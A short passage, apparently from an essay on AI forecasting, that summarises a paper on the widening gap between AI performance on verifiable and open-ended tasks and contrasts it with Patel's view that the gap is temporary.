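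Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. If the chasm keeps growing, the fourth premise becomes truer with each new model, since learning on the job is mostly open-ended work. On Patel's new view, the chasm is temporary because progress on verifiable tasks will eventually lead to progress on open-ended ones.
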